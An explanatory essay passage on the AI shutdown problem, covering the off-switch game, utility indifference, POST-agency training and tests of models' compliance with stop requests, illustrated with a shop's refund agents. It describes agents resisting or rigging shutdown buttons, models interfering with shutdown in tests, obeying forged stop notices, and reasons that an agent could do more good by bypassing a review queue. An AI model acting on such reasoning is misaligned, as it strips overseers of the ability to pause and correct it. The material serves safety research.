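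In the off-switch game, a robot tries to benefit a person but is uncertain what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or block it. Suppose the robot is considering whether to issue a refund for a shop. A deserved refund is worth $10 to the shop in goodwill, an undeserved one loses $40, and the robot is 90% confident that this refund is deserved.

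- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = $5 on average.
- Switching off is worth nothing.
- Waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = $9.

The robot gains $4 by waiting, because the person blocks the refund only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

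The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. If the person decides correctly with probability *r*, waiting in this example is worth 9*r* − 4(1 − *r*) dollars, which exceeds $5 only when *r* is above 9/13, or about 69%.

| Robot's confidence that the refund is deserved | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect decision | How often the person must be right for waiting to pay |
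|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0 | $8 | More than 50% |
| 90% | $5 | $9 | More than 69% |
| 99% | $9.50 | $9.90 | More than 96% |
| 100% | $10 | $10 | Waiting never pays more |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is confidently wrong about fraud would reason the same way about its operator. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a very uncertain robot will wait for people so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. In the shop, such an agent would send every $40 refund to the review queue.

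The game fits an approval request better than a pause, because in the game the person judges one proposed action. An operator who pauses all 50 agents hasn't looked at the kettle refund. The agent can still infer from the pause that somebody has found a reason to doubt the shop's refunds in general, which should make it less confident about this one. It therefore has some reason to wait, though a weaker one than if the operator had rejected the refund itself.

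A throttle gives the robot even less reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's decision is replaced by a fixed probability of letting the action through, whatever its value, waiting is never better than the better of acting and switching off. If chance lets 60% of refunds through, waiting is worth 0.6 × $5 = $3, so the robot does better by acting at once for $5.

Applying this to queue depth is an inference that goes beyond the paper's results. A queue of 100 items is not evidence that the kettle refund is wrong, so an agent that wanted to do good could expect to do more good by bypassing the limit. The agent can also see the queue's length and change it, for example by bundling requests. But a long queue does indicate the reviewers' workload, so an agent that valued their time would have some reason to hold back.

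### Building acceptance into the goals

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, doubted that uncertainty was enough. They imagined an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It might test whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging. Because it is unsure only about the facts, a protest from its programmers wouldn't lead it to question its faulty goal.

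"Corrigibility" (2015) examines whether a goal could make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only helpers that obey the button, and do its normal job until the button is pressed.

Rewarding the agent for its job if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does, is the obvious approach, but it can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the job is worth 10. The agent gains by preventing the press if shutting down is worth 4, and by causing one, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose, if shutting down is worth 15. It is indifferent only if shutting down is also worth 10, and it stops being indifferent as soon as the reward it expects from the job changes.

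Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's, keeps the balance automatically. It adds a correction to the value of shutting down:

**f = E[job value | no press] − E[shutdown value | press]**

The agent now expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't make any effort to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues found two faults in this. The agent also won't make any effort to keep the button working, or to ensure that the programs it writes obey a pause. If it writes a script that sends refunds, and making the script obey the pause takes one extra line, it leaves the line out.

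The other fault appears when the agent can make the button press depend on a chance event. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of 5. If the agent builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The correction then makes both outcomes worth 10, so the agent prefers to build the device.

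Soares and colleagues argued that penalizing the agent for interfering with the button doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to interfere that the penalty didn't cover. They concluded that no known design met all their requirements.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by making shutdown a special case of a game like Hadfield-Menell's. It treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

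### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping the assumption that makes indifference between run lengths so delicate. In the usual theory, an agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long one will prefer the long one if that run improves even slightly. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent still prefers better runs to worse ones of the same length, but improving a run doesn't make the agent prefer it to a run of a different length. In practice, the agent chooses between lengths at random.

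The training method makes repetition less rewarding. An agent plays the same small game many times. In game *i*, it receives

**λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m**

where *c* is the value of the coins it collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths and *a* is how often it has already chosen this one. With *λ* at 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the agent has chosen the long run in both of its first two games. In the third, a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short one earns about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately, and its best policy is to pick at random.

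*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested this on grid games the agents hadn't seen in training. Two kinds of reinforcement learner scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. They also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents. A language model answering multiple-choice questions about similar games scored 0.96 for neutrality and a perfect 1.0 for its choice of coins.

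*Towards shutdownable agents*, a newer account of the work, adds a harder test in which language models could pay to influence when they shut down. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is encouraging because the training didn't cover this setting. But a control that fails about a quarter of the time wouldn't replace the shop's gate, and the models were answering questions rather than running a business.

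Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that random choice wastes good work. If a button gives the agent three more steps and brings a second coin within reach, a neutral agent still ignores the button half the time, however much the coin is worth. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness counts only performance at the chosen length.

In uncertain environments, two options usually leave the same run lengths possible. Thornley's answer is that the agent should then choose whichever option does better across those lengths and ignore how likely each length is. Thornley compares this to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying. Such an agent would work normally but wouldn't spend effort on staying switched on. The remaining drawback seems small for a refund agent, which doesn't need to decide how long it runs.

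Thorstad also questions whether agents need such unusual preferences. A dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. Likewise, a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply. Thornley regards that kind of agent as the first line of defence but doubts that developers can build it reliably, and so offers the proposal as a third line in case the first two fail.

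Neither side is mainly concerned with temporary pauses, and Thornley's condition may not cover them. If a run's length is measured only by the steps an agent takes, a pause doesn't change it. The agent could then prefer a run without a pause to an otherwise identical run with one, because customers get their money sooner.

### What developers train models to do

Developers address shutdown more directly than the theory does, by stating how their models should respond to it. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct or shut down AI systems. If Anthropic tells Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply, and say so if it disagrees. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, models should not treat avoiding shutdown as a goal in itself. Both documents go beyond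 indifference, since these models are supposed to have learned to accept a pause, whereas a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from one.

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Thorstad points out that the tests involved no serious harm and that clearer instructions removed the resistance in several leading models.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of a stop request affects compliance by inserting requests into recorded coding work and letting seven models verify the sender's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. Without the signature check, the failure rate of one model, Fable 5, rose from 0% to 23% on command-line tasks. This caution has some value, since Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32 fake requests hidden in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. But verification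 doesn't prevent every failure, since 61% of those in the recorded developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

These results suggest changing how the shop retrains its agents. Leaving the refusal and the wait out of the refund's score keeps the pause from counting against the agent, but it also discards examples of agents responding well to a pause. The shop could score that response as a separate task, giving credit for checking the pause identifier, saving an accurate note and ending the turn. Thorstad supports giving models more experience of shutdown requests in training. The shop would have to include forged notices among the examples, or its agents might learn to stop for any customer who writes "paused" in an email.
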